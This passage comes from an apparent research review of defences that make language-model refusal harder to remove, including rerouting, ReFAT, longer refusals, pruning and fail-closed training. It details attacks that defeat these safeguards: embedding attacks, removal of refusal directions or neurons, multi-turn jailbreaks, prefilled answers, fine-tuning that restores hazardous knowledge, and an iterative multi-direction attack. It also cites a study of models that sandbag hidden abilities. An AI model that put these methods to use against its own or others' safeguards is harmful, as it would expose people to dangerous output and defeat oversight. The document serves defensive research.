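| Optimised text added to the prompt | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
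| Compliant opening supplied | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering along a refusal direction | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Following instructions (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (average of six tests) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

The rerouted models lost almost no general ability. A steering attack that got harmful answers from Llama 3 nine times in ten mostly failed against the rerouted version, which supports the claim that protection no longer depends on refusal. But the attack used a fixed direction chosen to weaken refusal and didn't search for one that would disable the rerouting.

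The method also worked on other kinds of models. In a model that accepts images, rerouting reduced the success rate of adversarial images from 91.0 to 14.3 percent. In a Llama 3 model that could call software functions, it cut harmful actions from 82 to 14 percent, even when the researchers forced the model to begin a call.

In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, such as cybercrime, and tested each on all the categories. Protection was strongest in the category used for training, and in the others it depended on how closely they resembled that category. Rerouting therefore seems to work only when harmful activations resemble those from training.

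### Mistaken interruptions

Rerouting also interrupts some harmless replies, and estimates of how often vary greatly. Zou and colleagues tested models on 500 harmless requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and counted broken replies as refusals. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.0 to 3.4 percent in Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent in Llama 3. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6 percent of the same requests.

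The post *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published days after the code, reports a much larger increase in the rerouted model's refusals, from 4 to 38.5 percent on OR-Bench-80k, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Both results can be right, because everyday requests are seldom close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The second result shows that the model had become much worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones near that boundary, which would matter more to a doctor or a security researcher than to most users.

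One explanation is that the rerouted model reacts to alarming words. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a reader replied that the model must recognise more than keywords, because it also rejected a euphemistic question about killing someone and harmful requests translated into French. But testers in a later study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found that particular terms triggered the gibberish. One tester reported that even a general question about what doctors do could produce gibberish once the reply mentioned disease.

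Given this over-refusal, some of the fall in attack success may come from a stricter threshold, without any better recognition of harm.

### Attacks on embeddings and on words

An embedding-space attack alters the vectors that represent input tokens, so the input needn't correspond to any real words. Zou and colleagues' version succeeded less than 16 percent of the time against the rerouted models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler (2024) modified that attack and reached 100 percent on both released models. The first test had been too weak, as had the first tests of image defences that relied on obfuscated gradients.

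*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) suggests that such inputs succeed because the rerouting no longer detects the resulting activations as harmful. This explanation is tentative, since ordinary embedding-space attacks did not always disguise the activations.

One defence of rerouting is that few deployments face this attack. Users of a hosted model can send only text, and Zou and colleagues call access to the embeddings an unrealistically strong assumption. That access is realistic for open-weight models, but anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune them. For hosted models, the 100 percent success rate shows only that some inputs escape the rerouting. It has not yet been shown that an attacker can produce those inputs with text.

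Rerouting made ready-made text attacks much less effective. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a generator of adversarial text, succeeded against a rerouted Llama 2 on none of 100 requests in one test and 10 of 520 in another. But Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100 percent success rate on HarmBench with an adaptive, text-only attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker ample computing power to test whether defences could fail, and did not try to measure how hard each was to break. Their result therefore puts only a loose upper bound on the cost *C* of an attack through prompts. Rerouting may still make *C* considerably higher than it is for an ordinary model. The claim that word-level attacks became harder is well supported for attackers who use existing tools, but it does not mean that determined attackers fail.

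### Conversations with several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn use, in which a person sends one message and the model replies. Li and colleagues tested longer conversations by giving experienced testers 240 harmful requests. Up to three testers worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7 percent of the requests against the rerouted Llama 3, while six automated single-turn attacks together succeeded on 8.3 percent. Successful attempts took 14 minutes on average.

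Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures too directly, since people and programs worked under different limits. Rerouting did better than the two other openly available defences they tested, against which people succeeded on 75.4 and 87.9 percent of requests. Without the same test on the unprotected model, these figures don't show how much rerouting helped.

Automated tests ranked two related models in the wrong order. Cygnet, a proprietary version of Llama 3 that combines rerouting with other controls, had an average attack success rate of 0.8 percent in the original tests, compared with 3.8 percent for the model with rerouting alone. Human testers, however, succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4 percent of requests, more often than against the rerouting-only model.

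*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) did include the unprotected model for comparison. Automated multi-turn attacks pursuing ten harmful goals succeeded in 64.2 percent of attempts against Llama 3 and 54.2 percent against the rerouted version. The change varied widely by goal, from a fall of 48.5 percentage points to a rise of 9.6. These rates are rough, because there were only 20 attempts per goal and the automated judge didn't always agree with the researchers. Still, the overall fall of ten points is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the single-turn tests.

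Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the assumption behind rerouting. For each of five successful conversations, they had the model process the same final reply with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. A classifier trained on single-turn examples used the model's activations to label each token of the reply as harmful or not. It generally labelled a smaller share of tokens harmful as the researchers included more of the conversation. The share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request.

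The reply was identical each time, so the preceding conversation does affect the activations behind a harmful output, as expected from how attention works. The evidence comes from only five conversations of one type, and the classifier may have responded to differences other than harmfulness. Including long conversations in the training data might also improve protection, but developers would then have to cover the contexts in which harmful text can appear as well as the text itself. The original argument for rerouting was that developers wouldn't need to cover those contexts.

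### Fine-tuning and fixed edits

The original tests did not include fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rerouting and several other methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to restore that knowledge through further training. The rerouted model began with 25.1 percent accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing, and they counted the training steps it needed to pass 60 percent.

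At four of the five learning rates tested, the rerouted model needed 23 to 33 steps on average. At the lowest rate it needed about 300, with wide variation between runs. The unprotected model, which started at 48.2 percent, needed 10 to 30 steps at the four higher rates and 93 at the lowest. Rerouting therefore delayed the attacker by at most a few hundred steps, and part of that delay came from the rerouted model starting lower. The test covered stored knowledge, so the numbers may differ for harmful requests in general.

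*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a different outcome for models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed intervention on the model's internals recovered 99 percent of the hidden ability with an ordinary password lock, but none after rerouting. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent after rerouting. The fine-tuning result doesn't contradict Rosati and colleagues, because the models and tasks differed.

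The failure of the fixed intervention is the clearest evidence that rerouting can be harder to remove than refusal, although it covers only the interventions the researchers tried. The paper attributes the failure to the model applying the rerouting again every time it runs, so later layers disrupt whatever the intervention has repaired.

Projection may also fail if rerouting replaces the original activation instead of adding a signal to it. Suppose that a model's activation while it plans a harmful answer is (3, 4, 0), and that refusal adds 2 along the third axis. Projecting out that axis turns (3, 4, 2) back into (3, 4, 0), and the model can continue with its answer. But if rerouting has replaced (3, 4, 0) with (0, 0, 10), projecting out the third axis leaves (0, 0, 0), which doesn't bring the answer back. Removing a single direction could therefore be useless even when that direction is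 easy to find.

The ability may survive elsewhere in the model. Applying the same intervention to a rerouted model released by other researchers recovered 97 percent of the ability, as measured by a single answer token. Rerouting had mostly damaged the model's capacity to write the answer out, and longer answers had a coherence score of only 0.45, compared with about 1.0 for the ordinary lock.

### Whether rerouting is high-dimensional

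Because rerouting changes whole activations with thousands of entries, one might take it for an example of high-dimensional safety, and its failures for evidence against premise 4. But the training objective doesn't require many dimensions. Suppose that the original activations on harmful text all lie in a subspace smaller than the whole space. There is then a direction *u* perpendicular to all of them, so that

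*a·u = 0* for every original activation *a*

The rerouting loss is zero if the trained model sends every harmful activation to *u*, but also if it moves each one in its own perpendicular direction. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that the loss has no term to gather harmful activations together or to separate them from harmless ones. The number of directions along which they move therefore depends on chance and the training data.

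An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that one target direction can be enough to protect Mistral against some attacks. They tried a loss that pulled every harmful activation towards the same random vector. Six attacks succeeded 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 7.0 percent for ordinary rerouting, though the MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 7.1. The same loss failed to train properly in Llama 3.

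Recognising harm may not take many directions either. Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with classifiers that read the activations at every token and stopped the reply if they detected harm. They set the classifiers to interrupt about as many everyday requests as rerouting did. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) in five tests.

| Protection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
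| None beyond refusal training | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear classifier | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural network | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

A linear classifier uses only one direction, yet it achieved 89 percent of rerouting's reduction in Mistral and 80 percent in Llama 3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking for harm throughout the reply. The attacks did not target the classifiers, so these figures are little evidence of how well such checks would withstand an attacker who knew of them. Using more dimensions wouldn't necessarily help against that attacker. *Revisiting JBShield* notes that attackers have also bypassed a detector that scores activations across thousands of dimensions.

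Zou and colleagues tracked the angle and length of activations for a few harmful replies and found that rerouting changed their direction sharply and often made them much longer. Bullwinkel and colleagues projected activations onto the two axes of greatest variation. Harmful and harmless examples separated clearly in the rerouted model but only slightly in the original. Part of this difference may arise because they used the last layer of the original model but layer 20 of the rerouted one. Longer activations also account for more of the variance, so they would stand out on these axes even if they pointed in many directions.

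None of these studies measures the dimension of the displacement. One could compute *b − a* for many harmful texts and find the stable rank of the resulting matrix. That would describe where the activations go, but an attacker would care more about what triggers the rerouting. If a single direction triggered it on every prompt, removing that direction might disable the defence as completely as ablation disables refusal. The successful attacks don't show whether such a direction exists, because an input that doesn't trigger the rerouting bypasses the defence however many directions the trigger depends on.

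## Training refusal to rest on several directions

Representation rerouting leaves refusal as it is and targets the harmful answer. Other defences try to make refusal harder to remove by training a model to refuse while part of its usual mechanism is missing, or by changing the refusals it learns from. These defences are the most direct tests of premise 4. In their developers' tests, models trained this way kept most of their refusals after one direction was removed. It is much less certain that refusal in these models rests on several directions.

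### ReFAT: refusing without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. On a random share *p* of these examples, they remove the refusal direction at every layer. Training minimises

*L = −p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal) − log P(answer)*

where the last term covers harmless requests. To do well on the altered examples, the model has to find another way to refuse. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the method estimates it again every four steps.

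Ordinary adversarial training searches for an attack at each step, whereas ReFAT removes the refusal direction instead. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes per update, compared with 2,566 for a method that searches for adversarial text. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, because refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked high against 99 random vectors. This is weak evidence, since a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions has almost no component along any direction that matters.

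The table gives the attack success rate (%) when they removed the refusal direction.

| Model | Original | Same training data, direction kept | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

In Llama 3 and Mistral, adding refusal examples alone helped much less than ReFAT, so most of the gain came from removing the refusal direction during training. In Gemma, the examples alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. ReFAT also helped against prompt-based attacks. In Llama 3, it reduced the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewords a request from 29.9 to 11.5 percent. The side effects were small. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by four points in Mistral and hardly changed in the other two models, and MMLU scores changed by less than a point.

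With the direction removed, the trained Llama model often opened in a friendly tone but then refused. The direction apparently still influenced the opening, while something else produced the refusal. The model failed more often when an attack led it to answer in another language or in slang, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of prompts they used to estimate the direction.

ReFAT removes only one direction at a time. A model could satisfy this objective with two directions, using whichever one is intact.

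### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change the refusals a model is trained on, but not the training method. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing a refusal direction from the weights.) They suspect that refusal is concentrated because models learn short, formulaic refusals. Their training data pairs 4,289 harmful prompts with longer replies that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and then give an ethical reason. It also includes 5,711 harmless examples to preserve ordinary behaviour.

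The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions and MMLU scores, both in percent, before and after the removal of a refusal direction.

| Model and type of refusal | Refusal before | Refusal after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
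| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Under attack, refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 points in models trained on extended refusals, compared with 78 to 80 points in models without that training. In two of the three trained models, the attack also lowered MMLU scores by about five points, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with general ability. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. This omission matters because both Qwen models went from refusing about 93 percent of harmful questions to refusing all of them, and they may have become more cautious with harmless ones too. Another drawback is that the model explains something about a harmful topic before it declines.

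Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that training on longer refusals spreads the safety signal over more dimensions. They base this on the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction shrank this distance by 38 percent in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13 percent in the version trained on longer refusals. One direction therefore accounts for less of the difference in the second model, but this doesn't show that the rest of the difference controls refusal.

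Another explanation is that refusal moved to later tokens. The attack estimates its direction from activations on the prompt, before the reply begins. A model that always starts by describing the topic may not have to decide to refuse until it has written several sentences. Brugere and colleagues likewise describe the method as dispersing refusal across token positions. If so, an attacker might do better by estimating the direction from the reply.

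### Pruning and retraining

*Addition by Subtraction*, the defence by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, ranks a model's neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and treats the highest-ranked ones as safety-critical. It then fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimisation while switching these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. The method then switches them back on with their original weights, so the finished model has both the old mechanism and whatever replaced it.

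The table gives harm scores from 0 to 1 under two attacks, each run afresh on the finished model.

| Model | Removing neurons: original | Removing neurons: retrained | Removing a direction: original | Removing a direction: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

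When the attacker removed three times as many neurons, the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts rose from 2 to 4 percent in Gemma and stayed level or fell in the other models. The largest losses on tests of general ability were 3.7 points on a science test in Llama 3 8B and 3.2 points on MMLU in Llama 3.2 3B.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested in Gemma whether the pruning mattered. Under neuron removal, the harm score was 0.52 after preference training without pruning, 0.50 after pruning random neurons, and 0.23 after the full method. This is good evidence that pruning the right neurons helps. But they ran these controls only against neuron removal, so preference training alone might explain much of the resistance to directional ablation. They also don't measure how widely safety is spread in the finished models, and they use "denser" only to mean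 less dependent on the original neurons.

### The fail-closed loop

Coalson and Hong designed their training to produce several independent refusal pathways. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with the gradient-based method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds, and compute an orthogonal basis for the subspace they span.
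3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts with that whole subspace removed.

The third step applies the projection introduced earlier to every activation *h* on a harmful prompt, with the basis after *k* rounds as the columns of *Q_k*:

*h′ = h − Q_kQ_kᵀh*

The training objective is

*L = −log P(refusal, k directions removed) + λ · KL(original model, current model)*

The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original ones. Without it (*λ* = 0), a Gemma model complied with only 40.8 percent of harmless requests. The method removes nothing on harmless prompts and runs for ten rounds. Coalson and Hong keep the version that does best on a small separate set of attacks.

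Removing all the earlier directions together prevents the shortcut that ReFAT allows. Suppose the first round removes *r₁* and the model learns to refuse along *r₂*. If the second round removed only *r₂*, the model could return to *r₁*, which would be intact again. It could alternate between the two for ten rounds, and an attacker who removed both would stop every refusal. If the second round removes both, the model has to learn another way to refuse.

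The refusals in the training data come from the model itself. Attacks on Gemma succeeded more often when the refusals came from another model, perhaps because Gemma then learned a style instead of a new way to refuse. Low-rank updates worked nearly as well as full fine-tuning while training about 5 percent as many parameters, so a low-rank change can add protection as well as remove it.

### Results against prompts

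Coalson and Hong tested five models with six kinds of prompt attack, three of which adapted their prompts to each defended model. Over-refusal here is the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 28 | 54 |
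| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 6 | 4 |

Coalson and Hong report that the trained models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests, but this figure averages compliance on XSTest with compliance on ordinary instructions that almost every model answers. On XSTest alone, average over-refusal rose from 7.6 to 20.4 percent. The models lost little general ability. Their average score on six tests fell from 63.4 to 62.9 percent, and their MT-Bench score from 6.6 to 6.3.

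The other defences in the comparison refused far more harmless requests. The table averages the same five models.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 38.8 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 4.5 | 53.6 |
| Examples of recovering from a harmful opening | 11.1 | 41.2 |

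DeepRefusal resembles ReFAT but removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations that produce harmful answers, and trains the model to resist them. It isn't designed to create separate pathways, yet its attack success rate differed from that of fail-closed alignment by only 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.051). The advantage of fail-closed alignment over latent adversarial training is therefore mainly in usefulness, which is worthwhile but isn't evidence that redundancy stops more attacks.

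Some weaknesses remained. One attack that disguises the wording of a request still succeeded 21.5 percent of the time against Gemma 2 9B, whereas latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal stopped it completely. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer worked 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B, even though prompt attacks almost never did. The model's refusals still depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, even if they also depend on several directions. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models and note that refusal may work differently in them.

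### Whether the ten directions are redundant

To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions found during training from the finished Llama 3 8B, one more at each step. Removing all ten raised attack success only from 0 to 1 percent. When they repeated the test on a model whose training had removed only one direction at a time, attack success rose steadily to 97 percent, which is consistent with the shortcut described above.

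The contrast shows that removing the directions together during training makes a large difference. But the 1 percent figure is odd evidence for redundancy among the ten. In the invented mechanism with three detectors, any one detector could trigger refusal, and removing all three stopped it. If these ten directions were the detectors, removing all of them should have stopped refusal too. The model must be refusing by some other means, which its last round of training rewarded. The test doesn't show whether it now uses one direction or many.

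The remaining evidence supports fewer than ten directions. When each direction was added separately to activations on harmless prompts, five reduced compliance below 80 percent, and three of those reduced it below 10 percent. The first five were also two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Different prompt attacks weakened these five in different proportions, by 10 to 58 percent, so some signal always remained. Four directions reduced compliance below 80 percent in one Gemma model, and six did in another.

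The last five directions had almost no activation on any prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds led the model to refuse through non-linear mechanisms that a search for directions can't capture. The loop itself may also be responsible, because it adds its best candidate each round even if the earlier rounds have worked and no single direction disables refusal any more. A new direction of length 1 needs only a component longer than 0.00001 outside the span of the earlier ones, so a late direction could be almost entirely a combination of them.

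Refusal was also harder to disable in the trained models by removing neurons. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of 85 percent or more with less than an 8 percent loss of accuracy on general tests, while the trained models reached that rate only with a loss of about 19 percent. This result bears on premises 3 and 4, because the attacker can still remove refusal but ends up with a worse model.

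### Searching again in the finished model

An attacker wouldn't have the list of directions from training and would search the published model instead. Coalson and Hong test this in an appendix by estimating a new direction for each finished model and removing it. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and the last column is the average for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models.

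| Training | Llama 3 8B, difference in means | Llama 3 8B, gradient search | Four models, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 92.0 | 93.0 | 73.4 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 0.0 | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Examples of recovery | 2.0 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5 | 23.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |

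In Llama 3 8B, removing one newly found direction weakened refusal far more than removing all ten old ones. The 1 percent figure therefore overstates how well the model withstands an attacker who searches for new directions. Still, 17 percent is far below 93 percent, and the method had the lowest average across the four models. No single direction that the search found could disable most refusals, so these models have some redundancy.

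In Llama 3 8B, two defences not designed for redundancy did slightly better against the gradient search. One of them only adds recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues used. Resistance to losing one direction is therefore not a reliable sign that training has created separate pathways.

The missing test is to remove several newly found directions together. An attacker could find one direction in the finished model, remove it, search for another that still produces refusals, and repeat. This is the training loop without the retraining, so it would be easy to run. If refusal collapsed after two or three rounds, the defence would have made the attack only slightly harder. If refusal survived many rounds, or the model became useless first, premise 4 would have much stronger support.

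### Older defences under new attacks

Brugere and colleagues retrained six earlier defences on up to eight models and compared them with their own, INSEP. One of their attacks removes several local directions instead of a single average one. The table gives average harm scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives each defence's lowest score in any model for coherence, answering the question asked, or complying with harmless requests. A low value there means the defence badly damaged at least one model.

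| Defence | One direction removed | Several directions removed | Lowest quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.518 | 0.928 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.671 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.621 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.229 | 0.103 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.132 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.170 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

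ReFAT did worse than no defence, even against the removal of one direction, which it was built to withstand. After a search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5 7B, the best version that Brugere and colleagues report scored 0.398 on their combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 0.503 for the undefended model. This contradicts the original results, and the reason is unclear. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their own comparison because it had no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results. The discrepancy may therefore come from details that others haven't managed to recreate, but for now the original figures have little independent support.

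ART also trains models to keep refusing after an estimated direction is removed, but lowered harm only modestly. Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and latent adversarial training seem to work better against attacks on several directions, but each ruined at least one model. For example, the smallest Llama model refused 87 percent of harmless requests after latent adversarial training.

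Removing several directions produced less harm than removing one in the undefended models and in every defended group except INSEP and the aliases, so the extra directions can't explain ReFAT's poor results. Brugere and colleagues did not re-test extended refusals, *Addition by Subtraction* or fail-closed alignment, and the figures above for those three come from their original papers.

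## Whether more dimensions make refusal harder to remove

The defences above were designed to spread refusal over more of the model, but the number of dimensions it occupied afterwards was rarely measured. Testing premise 4 requires measuring both dimension and robustness in the same models. The few studies that do so give the premise some support when an attacker removes a single direction. There is much less evidence that extra dimensions would stop an attacker who removes several directions.

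### Repeated openings and concentrated gradients

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets traces the concentration of refusal to the way refusals begin. Suppose that a developer trains a model to open a refusal with the token *r*. The gradient of the loss for that token, with respect to the model's final activation, is

*g = Wp − w_r*

where *w_r* is the output vector for the token, and *Wp* is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards *w_r*. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts towards the same vector, unless differences in *Wp* outweigh it.

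The lemma on stable rank mentioned earlier makes this precise. It concerns the matrix *E* that marks the first token of each of *N* refusals with a 1. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are orthogonal and the squared singular values are just the number of times each token occurs. These add up to *N*, which gives

*sr(E) = N / (count of the most common token) = 1 / (share of the most common token)*

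The stable rank is therefore 1 when the most common opening accounts for all refusals, and 4 when it accounts for 25 percent. The share of the most common opening matters more than the number of different openings. If one of 16 openings accounts for 60 percent of the refusals, the stable rank is only 1.67.

Removing a single direction should be less effective when the stable rank is higher. For any matrix *M* of activation differences, the best single direction contains a share *1/sr(M)* of the total squared length, and *k* directions contain at most *k/sr(M)*. An attacker who had to remove 90 percent of a signal with a stable rank of 4 would therefore need to remove at least four directions. In OLMo-2 1B, the differences between harmful prompts and the average harmless one had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, so removing one direction could eliminate at least a third of the signal and sometimes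 nearly all of it.

The lemma describes the training data, so it can't by itself show what happens inside the model. Labunets also proves a limit on how much an idealised layer can change the stable rank of the gradients passing back through it, but the limit may become too loose to be useful over many layers. The case for a link between openings and robustness therefore depends on experiments.

### Experiments with varied openings

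One experiment compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that OLMo-2 1B refused. The dataset's own replies to the prompts began with between 1 and 16 different tokens, depending on the set. Sets with more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation increased harmful answers less on those sets. But because the model was the same each time, the difference must come from the prompts. A more varied set may be harder to summarise with one average direction, so this result doesn't show that varied training made the model more robust.

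Labunets tested that more directly by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts. Each copy learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in roughly equal numbers. Labunets then compared the earliest version of each copy that refused at least 60 percent of the prompts. Copies trained on more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals when their own refusal direction was removed.

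Labunets also followed two copies throughout training. The largest fall in the refusal rate under ablation was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. By the lemma, the stable rank of the training targets was 8 with 8 openings and at most 13.3 with 16, since 40 refusals don't divide evenly among 16 openings. This increase reduced the largest fall by about a third, but on 40 prompts the difference is only seven refusals.

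Something other than stable rank also affects robustness. In both copies, ablation removed fewer refusals as training continued. In the published versions of OLMo-2 1B, the refusal direction and stable rank were already close to those of the final model after supervised fine-tuning, but ablation removed far fewer refusals at that point than after the later stages of training.

The attack in these experiments estimated its direction from the same prompts it was tested on, which favours the attacker, but it removed only one direction, which favours the defender. A higher stable rank should weaken a single-direction attack almost by definition, but premise 4 also requires that removing several directions be substantially harder. Labunets did not test whether it is, and considers varied refusals alone "unlikely a complete defense".

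### Latent adversarial training in Llama 2

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first had only its ordinary safety training, the second also had adversarial training on its input embeddings, and the third also had latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. The researchers expected latent adversarial training to disperse the representation of refusal.

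They computed the differences in activation between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and measured how much of the variance lay along each principal component. They then removed each model's refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusal after ablation | 95% confidence interval |
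|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 to 23.9 |
| Adversarial, embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 | 33.9 to 42.3 |
| Adversarial, latent | 54 | 20 | 16.9 | 13.7 to 20.1 |

Latent adversarial training concentrated about 74 percent of the variance in two components, the opposite of the expected effect. If these shares come from squared singular values, the stable ranks are the reciprocals of the shares in the first column, or about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9. The models with higher stable ranks kept more refusals, as premise 4 predicts.

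This is weak support. The confidence intervals for ordinary and latent adversarial training overlap, so only the model trained on embeddings clearly differs from the others. Three models would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. It is also odd that a slightly higher stable rank went with almost twice as many refusals. Embedding-space training may have helped for reasons that have little to do with dimension. Coalson and Hong also found it more resistant to ablation than latent adversarial training in Llama 3 8B, but they didn't measure how concentrated refusal was in the two models.

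Abbas and colleagues found that the direction from the latent-trained model suppressed refusal best in all three models. The latent-trained model also resisted the ordinary model's direction better than its own. Testing it only with the ordinary model's direction would therefore have made latent training look like a stronger defence than it was.

The variety of disturbances used in training may matter more than their number. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), training against 64 disturbances to the activations, chosen to differ from one another, gave the same robustness as training against a full set. A method that used a single disturbance in each round did worse. However, refusal in the finished model may occupy more or fewer directions than the ones disturbed in training.

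### Concentration and merged models

Developers can add a skill to a model by merging, which adds a specialised model's weight changes to the original model's weights. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that merged models with similar refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests could differ greatly in their resistance to prompt attacks. The researchers then checked whether how concentrated a "safety subspace" was in the original model's weights explained the difference. The effective rank here is the participation ratio, and the last column compares the two largest singular values.

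| Original model | Under prompt attacks | Effective rank | Largest singular value / second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (two sizes) | Fragile | 1.014 and 1.020 | 89.6 and 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Robust | 1.017 | 76.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Robust | 1.013 | 95.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Already unsafe without an attack | 1.018 | 76.2 |

Phi-4-mini had the most concentrated subspace and was robust, while the two fragile Qwen models were near opposite ends of the concentration range. Ma and colleagues conclude that concentration in the weights doesn't predict fragility.

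But the way they estimated the subspace makes this a weak test. They took each model's weights and subtracted those of a public copy from which someone had already removed a refusal direction. As shown earlier, that edit subtracts *r(rᵀW)* from a matrix *W*, so the difference between the two versions has rank 1 whether refusal in the original model occupied one dimension or a hundred. The effective ranks in the table therefore mostly describe the edit, and we can infer little about refusal from their small differences. The fragility scores also come from prompt attacks, whereas premise 4 is mainly about removing a mechanism from the model, so the lack of a relationship is hardly evidence against that premise.

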